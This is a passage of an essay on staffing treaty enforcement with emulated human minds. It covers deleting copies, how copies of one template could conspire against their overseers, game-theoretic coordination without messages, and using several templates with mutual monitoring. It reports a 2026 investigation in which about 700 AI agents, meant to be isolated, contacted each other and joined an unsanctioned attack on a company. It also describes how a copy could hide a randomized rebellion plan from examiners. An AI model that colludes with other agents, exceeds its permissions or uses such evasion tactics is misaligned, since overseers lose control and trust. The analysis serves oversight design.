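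How bad deleting an emulation is depends partly on what one thinks a person is. On Parfit's view very little may be lost, while on a narrower view somebody with her own thoughts has died. Emulations might also have no conscious experience, in which case deletion would not harm them, but nobody knows how to find out.

Consent would make the practice easier to defend. Hanson points out that an emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed, including when it would end. An enforcer on her ninth day would then remember having agreed to be deleted on the tenth. But she could not be free to change her mind, because resets protect the principals only if they also apply to copies that object, and a drifted copy would be especially likely to object. A treaty that relied on resets would therefore require deleting some people against their will, even if the template had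 consented.

Operators could pause and store old copies instead of ending them, which might satisfy some critics. But a stored inspector still knows the military secrets of every country she has searched, so governments would have to trust whoever kept the archive never to restart her.

Resentment of deletion could also lead to revolt. An enforcer who stops accepting it on the eighth day of a ten-day term has two days to act and no reason to wait. Examiners should therefore ask copies about deletion at the end of a term, when they have something to lose, as well as at the beginning.

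A fresh copy, however, would feel no anger about how her predecessors were treated unless someone told her about it. Principals could avoid some resentment by keeping the number of deletions secret, but an enforcer who found out might trust them much less.

### Returning to a flawed template

Even perfectly run resets would only return each enforcer to the template. If the person the parties chose is prejudiced against one of them, every copy starts with that prejudice and regains it at every reset. In the example, resets keep the number of drifted copies to about 500, but a flaw in the template would affect all one million.

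Frequent resets could also prevent an enforcer from improving. Suppose an inspector would need a month among people she had always distrusted to realise that she had been unfair to them. A ten-day term would end before she realised this. If operators let her serve longer under supervision, a fresh copy would still have the old prejudice and might report her for drift. The principals could remove the flaw by changing the template, but they would first have to discover it, and their most trusted advisers might be other copies of the same person.

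## Why copies of one mind could conspire easily

An inspector who wants to turn against the treaty parties has to find colleagues who will join her. Asking human colleagues is risky, but if her colleagues are copies of her, she can guess their answers from her own. If the template they were copied from is flawed, every disloyal enforcer would therefore have many likely accomplices and would avoid some of the difficulties that protect governments from human plotters.

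### Why human coups fail

About half of all attempted coups fail. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh tries to explain why, using data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. Two officers may want different sides to win, but both would usually rather end up on the same side than order their men to shoot at each other. A review in War on the Rocks contrasts this with two older views of coups, as battles and as violent elections.

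Singh argues that plotters win by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won. They bluff senior officers into believing that most units have defected, which he calls "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. An officer who fears being on the losing side then joins them, and the bluff starts to come true. This is why plotters so often seize radio stations first. Officers who hear a broadcast learn what is happening and know that the other officers have heard the same news. This common knowledge is central to Singh's argument, and Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces the idea to the work of Michael Chwe.

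In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz doubts that control of information matters as much as Singh claims. Turkish soldiers took over the state broadcaster and CNN Turk in 2016, and their coup still failed. In Ghana in 1967, plotters created enough confusion to discourage senior officers from resisting, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz thinks loyalty mattered more than messaging in that case.

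Both explanations depend on officers differing from one another. Singh's plotters have to bluff because they cannot know who will support them, and the Ghanaian government survived because some officers did not support the plotters. In a force staffed from a single template, the mid-level officers would be copies of the plotters.

### Twenty plotters with one mind

Imagine a plot among 20 human officers, each of whom has a 5 per cent chance of informing on the others. If they decide independently, the secret survives with probability

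0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

If twenty copies each had a 5% chance of informing but always decided alike, their secret would survive with probability 0.95. The average number of informers would be one, the same as if they decided independently, but either all twenty would inform or none would. A plot among such copies would be as safe with a thousand members as with two, whereas human plotters can keep a secret better by recruiting fewer people.

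Real copies would not match perfectly. If each one also had a 0.1 per cent chance of informing for reasons of its own, such as a friendship with somebody the plot would harm, a plot of 20 copies would stay secret with probability 0.93. The probability would fall to 0.35 for 1,000 copies and to about one in 23,000 for 10,000. Very small differences between copies could therefore expose a large conspiracy, and drift would produce such differences unless resets removed them. A disloyal clan would do better to rely on a few copies in important posts.

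The same correlation protects the principals if they have chosen a loyal template, because none of its copies would plot. Suppose one candidate in ten would join a plot if given the opportunity. In a group of 20 human officers, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one would join. In a group of 20 copies of one candidate, there is a 90 per cent chance that none would join and a 10 per cent chance that all would. A government guarded by copies would therefore face fewer plots, but any plot that did arise might include all of its guards.

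Because copies tend to behave alike, examiners can also judge a whole clan by testing a few of them. But repeating the same test on a second copy would add little, since a template that fooled the examiners once would probably fool them again. They would learn more by putting each copy through a different crisis.

A template could make a planned rebellion harder to detect by resolving, before the examiners saved her mind, that each copy would rebel only if she drew one particular number out of a thousand. Examiners who tested 100 copies would miss the plan about nine times in ten, yet a million serving copies would include about 1,000 rebels. The plan would require unusual self-discipline and a source of random numbers that the operators did not control.

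### Acting together without a message

Investigators often catch plotters by intercepting their messages, but copies of one mind might be able to act together without communicating. The usual way to study this is with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, sets up the game with two prisoners in separate rooms. Each can take a thousand dollars or leave it. Each also receives a million dollars if and only if the other leaves his thousand.

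| | Second prisoner leaves the thousand | Second prisoner takes the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| First prisoner leaves the thousand | Both get $1,000,000 | First gets $0, second gets $1,001,000 |
| First prisoner takes the thousand | First gets $1,001,000, second gets $0 | Both get $1,000 |

If investigators were questioning two suspected plotters, they might offer each one $1,000 to inform on the other. Each suspect would also keep their freedom, valued here at $1,000,000, if the other stayed silent. Whatever the second suspect does, the first is $1,000 better off informing. If both follow this reasoning, each ends up with $1,000 when each could have had $1,000,000.

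The case looks different if the second prisoner is a replica of the first. Two perfect replicas would make the same choice, so the only possible results are that both leave the money or both take it. An imperfect replica can be enough. Let p be the chance that the other prisoner chooses as you do, and let r be the small prize divided by the large one. Leaving the thousand brings an expected p × $1,000,000, while taking it brings $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Leaving it is better when

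p > (1 + r) / 2,

which is 0.5005 with these prizes, barely better than a coin toss.

Suspects who reasoned this way would be hard to turn into informants. They keep quiet as long as r, the reward for informing, is less than 2p − 1, where p is the chance they give to both choosing alike. Two people who put that chance at 60 per cent would inform once the reward was worth more than a fifth of their freedom, while two copies who put it at 95 per cent would hold out until the reward was worth more than nine-tenths.

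Lewis rejects this reasoning. He would take the thousand no matter how alike the prisoners were, because his choice has no effect on whether he gets the million. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) replied with the example of a universe in which a perfect double occupies the other half. A man who throws a stone in his half makes certain that his double throws one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it guarantees results as well as real causation does.

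They disagree about which choice is rational, but the principals of an enforcement body would need to know which choice their template would make. If she agreed with Lewis and cared only about her own reward, each of her copies would inform for a small payment. Examiners could test this by offering her the payment in a staged plot.

Many intelligent people seem to side with Lewis. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invited 20 people to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with one another (Hofstadter 1985). He hoped they would notice that they were all in the same position, conclude that the same reasoning would lead them all to the same choice, and therefore cooperate. He called people who think this way superrational. Fourteen of the 20 defected. The defectors received $43 each and the six cooperators $15 each, but everyone would have received $57 if all had cooperated.

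One of the players, Scott Buresh, used his own mind as a model of the others. He felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, guessed that a third of the group would cooperate, and then defected because it paid better. His guess was nearly right. Several of Hofstadter's friends heard the superrational argument and still rejected it. They were not copies, and had good reason to doubt that the others would think as they did, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a clan would play. It does suggest that a template might understand the argument and refuse to act on it.

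Similar minds might also panic together. Hofstadter describes a game invented by the mathematician Bob Wolf, in which 20 people sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is worthwhile if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that all 19 others will do the same. If the others decide independently, this requires each of them to have less than about an 11 per cent chance of pushing. With 1,000 players, the limit falls to about 0.23 per cent.

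A player who feels a slight doubt may infer that everyone else feels it too, which gives her a reason to doubt more. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt". Copies considering a rebellion would be in much the same position, except that they would be deciding whether to report to their principals instead of whether to press a button. They would have no reason to panic if they were sure they would all make the same final choice, but if they knew only that they all had the same doubts, they might rush to report one another.

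### Plans for identical programs

Game theorists have proved stronger results for software that can read other software. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a computer program that can compare itself with the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise.

Let a be each player's payoff when both cooperate and d the payoff when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets c and the cooperator gets b, where c > a > d > b. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Each then gets a. A player who switches to any other program makes the opponent's program defect and so gets at most d, which is less than a, so neither player can gain by switching. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea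 back to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

A plot usually needs its members to do different jobs, and identical reasoners may all choose the same one. Hofstadter considers a group of 20 in which exactly one person must act. Each does best by acting with probability 1/20. The chance that exactly one acts is then about 38 per cent, falling towards 37 per cent as the group grows.

Tennenholtz's general theorem does not need dice. Every player submits the same program, which assigns each player a different action according to the player's number and has the others punish anyone who submits a different program. He proves that this can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold that player to. Enforcers would have staff numbers, or at least different postings, so a template who had worked out a plan before operators saved her could give each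 copy its own part.

These results rest on assumptions that emulations would not fully meet. Two copies that have run for even a minute have different memories, so a program that required an exact match would treat them as different. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this sort of reason. They study programs that run the opponent's program, and therefore treat opponents that act alike in the same way. An emulation could do something similar by imagining herself in a colleague's place, though she would be less certain of the result than a program that runs the other's code. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), earlier work on cooperating with similar players had discussed near-copies only informally.

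### What a silent plot would need

Copies could rebel together without messages only if they reasoned alike, had the same relevant information and shared a goal that their principals opposed.

Fresh copies would easily reason alike often enough to pass Lewis's threshold, but a coup could require closer agreement. If 1,000 copies each had a 99 per cent chance of joining, about ten would stay out, and any one of them could raise the alarm. Copies are most likely to disagree when the template herself would have been undecided, since a slightly different morning might then change a copy's decision. If she were determined to rebel, almost all her copies would join, but examiners would also be most likely to notice that determination.

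The copies would have more trouble getting the same information. One inspector may have watched a government hide a weapon while another spent a quiet week in a friendly port. Even if they had all decided to rebel eventually, they would need to choose the same moment, which would be hard to arrange through Shulman's short public messages. A public event could set the moment for them. If the treaty parties announced that they were about to retire the template, every copy would hear the news at the same time and know that the others had heard it, as happens in a coup when the plotters broadcast from a captured radio station. The parties would be safer if they took the copies out of service before making the announcement.

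A copy that heard such news might also suspect a test. If the copies thought alike, one that rebelled in a staged crisis would reveal the intentions of the others, so the principals could discourage rebellion by staging frequent false alarms.

Whether copies would share a goal depends on what the template wants. They would probably agree about politics and the value of the treaty, but if each wanted money or comfort for herself, they would be rivals. An online essay, *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, distinguishes two reasons for cooperating with a replica, sympathy for it and the expectation that it will choose as you do. Selfish copies would have only the second reason. Copies who cared only about the same result would not be in a prisoner's dilemma, since neither could gain by betraying the other, but they would still have to agree on a plan and a time.

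Altruism between copies might also fade. A copy who makes a sacrifice for another remembers making it but has no memory of the benefit. After enough sacrifices she may become less generous, even if she still believes that each one was worth making, though she could continue to cooperate for mutual advantage long afterwards. The loss of altruism would gradually weaken a clan whose members served together for years, but a reset would undo it, because a fresh copy remembers no sacrifices. Principals who reset their enforcers to keep them loyal would therefore also preserve the enforcers' solidarity with one another.

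### Hanson's doubts

Shulman thinks copies with the same stable motives could solve collective action problems even without a legal system to enforce their agreements. This would be especially useful to conspirators, because they can't take their disputes to court. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values help people coordinate less than one might expect, and that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". For example, two commanders who want the same victory may still attack on different days.

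Hanson also doubts that shared values can extend very far. He observes that successful systems in nature and in human organisations often enforce loyalty on a small scale but achieve much less of it on a large one. For example, values are more uniform within one animal's brain than across its family or species, and within a team or firm than across a nation. He thinks this is partly because the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances.

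Hanson also thinks that making minds more loyal would probably sacrifice something else, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long been fitting people for loyal teams. If more value sharing were worth that sacrifice, it would justify organisations somewhat larger than today's, but still far smaller than one that spans the world. He thinks emulations could get most of the benefits Shulman describes through property rights, contracts and trade. In a note added to his post, he concedes that copies of one highly trained worker would find it easier to agree on values and could therefore coordinate "a bit better".

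Contracts are a good answer in an economy with courts and police, but they help treaty parties less, because the enforcement body itself would have to make the agreement binding. Hanson's point about scale is stronger, since Shulman expects copies to police the whole world. But Hanson draws it from systems whose parts can evolve separately for a long time, and frequently reset copies would have much less time to grow apart.

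Language models offer a little evidence of how many copies might conspire. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were in contact in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an unsanctioned attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Most were probably copies of one internal model, since Ryan Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to the other model involved. At least one agent refused to join, according to the investigators, and most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part. This is weak evidence about emulations, because language models are not copies of a person and their training may give them habits that no vetted human template would have. The agents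 that took part could also exchange messages, so the case does not show that copies can coordinate without communicating.

If Hanson is right, clans would find it harder to coordinate either worldwide inspections or a coup than Shulman's argument implies. But inspectors have to work together for years, in places that give them very different experiences, while a coup might need only a few copies to work together for an hour. Hanson's objections therefore apply more strongly to a worldwide police force than to a plot by 20 newly made copies with access to the same control room.

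## Using several templates instead of one

A plot among copies of one template is easy to organise because the same person holds every post. The treaty parties could instead fill the posts with copies of several people, so a rebel would have to win over strangers. This would help only if the templates did not all turn disloyal for the same reason.

Two failures, A and B, are independent if learning that one has occurred does not change the probability of the other, or P(A | B) = P(A). In a common-cause failure, a single defect or event makes several parts fail together. A force copied from one template is vulnerable to such failures because every copy starts with the same flaws.

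### Five templates in place of one

Suppose that each vetted template has a 2 per cent chance of a hidden disloyalty of its own. Suppose also that there is a 0.5 per cent chance of a flaw that makes every template disloyal, whoever the parties choose. These figures are invented. If a disloyal template always leads to capture, the chance of capture with one template is

1 − 0.98 × 0.995 ≈ 0.025.

Now let the parties divide the posts equally among five templates, and suppose that seizing power takes the copies of at least three. The chance that three or more templates each have their own disloyalty is

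10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008.

With the common flaw included, the total risk is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.00008 ≈ 0.0051. Using five templates therefore cuts the risk from 2.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and the common flaw accounts for more than 98 per cent of the remaining risk.

However, the chance that at least one of the five is disloyal rises to 1 − 0.995 × 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. The copies of one disloyal template might be too weak to seize power but could still sell a weapon design or warn a violator about an inspection. Whether they are too weak depends on how the parties divide power among the templates.

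| Templates in the force | Disloyal templates needed to seize power | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1 | 10.1% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.5% |

The parties could easily create the worst of these cases by accident. If they gave each clan the job that suited it best, one might run the computers and another the weapons, and either might be able to take over alone. Five templates would then be four times as dangerous as one. The parties can avoid this by requiring several clans to agree before anyone uses force.

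In the example, the mixed force can be safer than a single template even if a government's fifth choice of template is less trustworthy than its first. Each of the five could have about a 13 per cent chance of its own disloyalty before the mixed force became as dangerous as a single template with a 2 per cent chance.

Adding more templates would barely reduce the total risk, because even a hundred would leave the 0.5 per cent risk from a common flaw. Halving each template's own risk would also make almost no difference, but halving the risk of a common flaw would cut the total to 0.26 per cent. So once the parties have several templates, they should spend most of their effort on whatever the templates have in common.

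If one template turns out to be disloyal, it might be a mistake to hand its clan's posts to the other four clans. The discovery raises the chance that any other given template is disloyal from 2.5 per cent to about 22 per cent, because the common flaw causes one in five cases of disloyalty.

Nobody could measure the 0.5 per cent, because to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one selection in 200 produces a common flaw, the parties would have to repeat the whole process of choosing templates about 600 times without finding one. Engineers have a similar difficulty with software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at such low failure rates. They also consider the subjective arguments for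 independence too weak to treat it as an axiom.

### Programs that failed together

Experiments can test independence when failures are more common. The experiments closest to this problem concern mistakes in software, not disloyalty in people. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Its supporters expected large gains in reliability because they assumed that separately written programs would rarely fail on the same input.

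Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each to write a program that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

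Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved both universities, so distance did not prevent them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as if it is zero. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some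 parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students attacked the experiment, complaining that the problem was too small, the programming casual and the testing inadequate. In their own later experiment, they had removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting them, and only two of those faults were identical.

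Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. This had happened in their own programs, sometimes with faults in unrelated parts of the code. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs for independence and also rejected it. The group wrote in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that redundancy helps only to the degree that design faults show up independently.

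Knight and Leveson had the stronger case in this dispute, but they never claimed that voting was useless. In their experiment, a single program failed about 700 times in a million cases, while a group of three failed about 40 times. This gain was large but far smaller than the theory predicted, since a group of three independent programs with the same failure rates would have failed only about once.

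Their point about different faults is especially important for an enforcement body. One template might be ambitious, another might hate one of the governments, and a third might be too tender-hearted to let an emulation suffer. Examiners would find no flaw shared by all three. Yet if a government began torturing emulated prisoners, all three might rebel in the same week.

In 2026 two groups repeated this kind of experiment with programs written by AI. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original missile specification to 69 combinations of AI system, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further cases, two or more failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical error, drawing a circle through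 three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three. Voting reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. But the worst groups still failed 419 times, apparently because at least two of their members contained the same error, which voting could not correct.

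In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared ways of making programs different, using twelve language models, five programming languages and three styles of instruction on 224 problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24 per cent when all five came from the same model. Giving a model different instructions made almost no difference. Similarly, an enforcement body that gave copies of one template different briefings might get less protection than one that used copies of different people.

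In the same study, groups from a single model gained less from voting than mixed groups did, but they were still right more often on average, 94 per cent of the time compared with 91. This is probably because the best models supplied more of the single-model groups. One excellent template might likewise be safer than five mediocre ones, if the parties could tell which template was excellent.

These experiments probably understate the problem with disloyal enforcers, because a disloyal inspector, unlike a programming error, can look for allies in other clans. Two templates that had gone wrong for separate reasons could then act together.

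### Juries that share a mistake

Several templates could also help with honest mistakes, for instance by voting on whether a suspicious factory makes weapons. The standard argument for this is the Condorcet jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that an odd number n of jurors each have the same chance p of being right, and that they judge independently. The majority is then right with probability

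Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from n. If p is more than one half, a majority of three or more does better than one juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. With p at 0.6, five jurors are right 68 per cent of the time and 101 jurors about 98 per cent.

Mistakes that all the templates share limit this improvement. Suppose a violator's forged documents fool every template in 5 per cent of cases, and in the other cases each template is independently right 90 per cent of the time. One template is then right in 85.5 per cent of all cases, and a majority of five is right in 94 per cent. Adding more templates cannot raise this above 95 per cent.

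Correlated jurors can even do worse together than alone. Suppose exactly two of three templates are wrong in 15 per cent of cases, with each pair equally likely, and all three are right in the rest. Each template is then wrong in 10 per cent of cases, but the majority is wrong in 15 per cent. Kaniovski (2008) proved that when jurors' votes are positively correlated, enlarging the jury can make it less reliable until it reaches a certain size, after which further members help. He also found forms of dependence that don't affect a jury's competence, so knowing that votes are correlated is not enough to predict how well a jury will do. In *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Peleg and Zamir worked out conditions under which a jury with unequal and correlated members still becomes almost certain to be right as it grows.

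Kaniovski showed that a jury is more reliable when its members' votes are negatively correlated, so the parties have a reason to choose templates with opposite prejudices. Suppose one template never believes an accusation against her own country, another always believes it, and a neutral third is right 90 per cent of the time. The first two cancel each other out and the neutral template decides, so the majority is right 90 per cent of the time. If two of the three had the same prejudice, they would outvote the neutral one whenever they were wrong.

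### A guard for every star system

*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes an enforcement problem on a much larger scale. If people settle other galaxies, news of a crime could take millions of years to reach anyone who might punish it. The essay therefore proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent AI guard strong enough to overrule the colony that the probe founds. The guards would enforce a short universal code that protects property and forbids destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

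If all the guards were identical, a single bug could affect every settled star system, and nobody there would be strong enough to resist. Using several designs that enforce the same code might prevent this. But Forethought warns that each extra design raises the chance that at least one is flawed, and a flawed guard might let its star system "go rogue and destroy its lightcone", meaning everything that light from it could ever reach.

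With the figures from the five-template example, one design would leave a 2.5 per cent chance that every guard was flawed. Five designs, each guarding a fifth of the systems, would cut this to about 0.5 per cent but raise the chance that at least one design was flawed to 10 per cent. The expected share of systems with flawed guards would be 2.5 per cent in both cases. Several designs are safer if a flawed guard can ruin only its own system, because some of civilisation would almost certainly survive, but a single design is safer if one rogue system can destroy everything.

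A treaty enforcement body could escape this dilemma because it would work in one place. Its clans could share power over the same territory, while a guard in another galaxy has to be strong enough to act alone. But the parties would recreate the dilemma if they gave each clan its own continent to police. Whether a single bad clan could then ruin the world would depend on the weapons it could get.

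Forethought's scheme also has a common cause of failure that using different designs would not remove. The guards would accept changes to their rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a universal vote, so a forged order in the proper format could mislead all five designs as easily as one. Enforcers who took their orders from a single office would have the same weakness.

Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only the narrow code. It hopes that error correction and mathematically verified software could provide these guarantees. The Oxford roadmap supposes that engineers can build an emulation without understanding the mind in it. If so, nobody could verify a human template this way, and an enforcement body of emulations would have to rely more on division of power than Forethought's guards would.

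### Finding people who would fail differently

The most obvious way to get different templates is for each party to supply its own, as in Shulman's joint teams. A template secretly loyal to one government would then be unlikely to find the same loyalty in a rival's template. This arrangement helps less if the enforcers rebel on their own behalf, because templates from both sides might come to think they could run the world better than quarrelling governments.

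Templates from different cultures might not share some of these motives. An officer who grew up under a military dictatorship and one from a country with no army might disagree about when soldiers may disobey. Temperament could matter even more. A cautious person and an impulsive one who both lost faith in the treaty parties would probably not act at the same time, and the delay might give the principals time to respond.

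However the templates were chosen, they would share the traits that nearly everybody has. Most people fear death, get angry at betrayal and feel sympathy for those who share their situation, which for emulated enforcers would include regular deletion. If long resentment of deletion could turn any human being against the principals, every possible template would have that flaw. The two groups of students in the missile experiment had varied backgrounds but still made mistakes on the same geometry.

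Making the templates could also undo the differences between the people. Engineers might model every brain with the same database of cell types and chemical reactions. If the database understated the effect of a chemical that calms anger, every emulation would be more irritable than the person it came from, whatever her culture. If there were only one scanner, someone who tampered with it could hide the same trigger in every template. The parties could reduce both dangers by building separate scanners and modelling software, but this would be very expensive, and the second-best system might introduce new faults.

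Training the candidates together would have a similar effect. If all five spent two years at one academy under the same admired teacher, they might adopt her view of when an inspector should refuse an order. They would also get to know one another, which would make them easier to recruit into a plot.

A single selection test is dangerous because it can favour the wrong people. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates want power for themselves. They prepare carefully for the test and all pass, while only a tenth of the 980 honest candidates pass. The parties then choose from 118 people, 17 per cent of whom are disloyal. If they choose five at random, the chance that at least three are disloyal is about 3.4 per cent, more than 400 times as high as when each had a 2 per cent chance of being disloyal. The five people chosen might come from five continents and have nothing in common except that they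 passed the test.

Separate vetting teams would help if each designed its own tests and did not share them with the others. The parties could let a different team approve each template, so that one team's blind spot would let through only one bad choice. Or every team could examine every template, so that a disloyal candidate would have to deceive them all. The second arrangement is probably safer, but giving every team a veto could eliminate anyone unusual and leave five agreeable people with much the same character. Extra testing may also miss the flaws that matter. Knight and Leveson cite an experiment in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They think this makes sense because test designers are likely to make the same mistakes as the programmers. Similarly, an examiner who shares a template's idea of justified disobedience would not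 recognize it as a flaw.

### Several readings of one treaty

Templates chosen because they think differently may also read the treaty differently. If the treaty bans "offensive" research on diseases, one clan might allow a laboratory to make a virus more infectious in order to develop a vaccine, while another might shut the laboratory down. Every government would want the lenient clan to inspect it and the strict clan to inspect its rivals. A violator could also defend itself by pointing to the clan that had found nothing wrong.

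*AGI and Lock-in* raises a more serious worry, that if separate parts of an institution each hold their own version of its values, the versions may move apart until the parts come into conflict. Two armed clans might each come to see the other's reading of the treaty as a betrayal. Using a single template would reduce this danger but not remove it, because copies can drift.

Much of this disagreement would come from unclear wording. In the AI experiment, the missile specification left open which of two methods the programs should use to measure an angle. The methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding sometimes made their answers differ. Treaty language could likewise have readings that agree in every ordinary case and differ only in a rare one, perhaps during a crisis.

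Before signing, the parties could look for such cases by asking copies of all five templates to judge thousands of imaginary disputes. They could then rewrite any clause on which the templates disagreed. A single template would be much less useful for this, because her copies would mostly agree with each other, even on a reading that would surprise everyone else.

A longer treaty is not always safer. The UCLA group gave its programmers a 64-page specification that included the algorithms to use, and Knight and Leveson argued that the resulting programs were practically identical in design. If the treaty specified exactly how to search a factory, inspectors would rarely disagree, but a violator who found a gap in the procedure could hide from all five clans at once. The treaty would be safer if it defined in detail what it bans and let each clan decide how to look for it.

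The parties could leave the remaining disputes to a court whose rulings every clan had agreed to accept. This would prevent most conflicts over interpretation, but it would also give all the templates a new shared weakness, because anyone who controlled or impersonated the court could direct the whole force. Requiring several courts to agree would reduce this weakness but slow every ruling. For urgent cases, the treaty could let any clan order a short halt to suspicious work without waiting for a ruling, since mistakenly halting work for a few days would usually do much less harm than missing a weapon.

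## Mutual monitoring among rival clans

Clans that answer to different governments could also watch one another. Copies chosen by one government would have little reason to hide the crimes of copies chosen by its rival, so if a clan betrayed the treaty, several others might be eager to expose it.

James Madison made the classic argument for such rivalry in *Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US constitution. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He wanted each branch of government to have the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. He therefore argued that the members of one branch should have little say in appointing the members of another, and should not depend on them for their pay. Madison regarded elections as the main control on government and called rivalry an auxiliary precaution.

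In an enforcement body, each treaty party would play the role of Madison's voters. It would choose its own clan's template, pay for the clan's hardware and decide how long to keep the clan. A clan that let another seize power would lose its patron. The parties' distrust of one another, which makes the treaty hard to sign, would also help keep its enforcers in check.

### How many clans must agree

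If seven clans staff the enforcement body and using force requires the consent of five, then five disloyal clans could usurp power, and three could paralyse the body by refusing consent. In general, if k of n clans must consent, usurpation takes k clans and paralysis takes n − k + 1. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so with a fixed number of clans, the parties can make one harder only by making the other easier.

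The table shows the trade-off if each of the seven clans independently has a 10 per cent chance of being disloyal. The 10 per cent figure is invented, and a flaw shared by several clans would raise the risk of usurpation far above the values shown.

| Clans that must consent | Clans needed to usurp power | Chance of that many being disloyal | Clans needed to paralyse | Chance of that many being disloyal |
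|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.27% | 4 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.018% | 3 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.0006% | 2 | 15% |
| 7 | 7 | 0.00001% | 1 | 52% |

Requiring unanimity almost rules out usurpation, but it lets a violator escape punishment by corrupting just one clan. The parties could partly avoid this problem by setting different thresholds for different actions. Inspecting a factory might require the agreement of only two clans, since an unnecessary search does little harm, while attacking it would require five.

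The identity of the clans' patrons matters as much as their number. If two rival powers each supplied three clans and a neutral country supplied the seventh, a threshold of five would stop either power's clans from using force without at least one clan from the other side. But the three clans of a power caught cheating could block any action against it. With a threshold of four, the neutral clan could side with the accusers and break the deadlock. It would then decide every serious dispute, and both powers would have a strong reason to corrupt it. A treaty with many parties would suffer less from this problem than a treaty between two.

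A voting rule also restrains the clans only if they cannot use force without the votes. Four clans that held most of the weapons would not need a fifth clan's vote, so the weapons would have to stay locked until five clans released them.

### Generals who send false orders

Clans that vote by exchanging messages have to cope with liars. In 1982 the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described this problem with a story about Byzantine generals who surround a city and must agree on whether to attack. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but he or some of them may be traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered.

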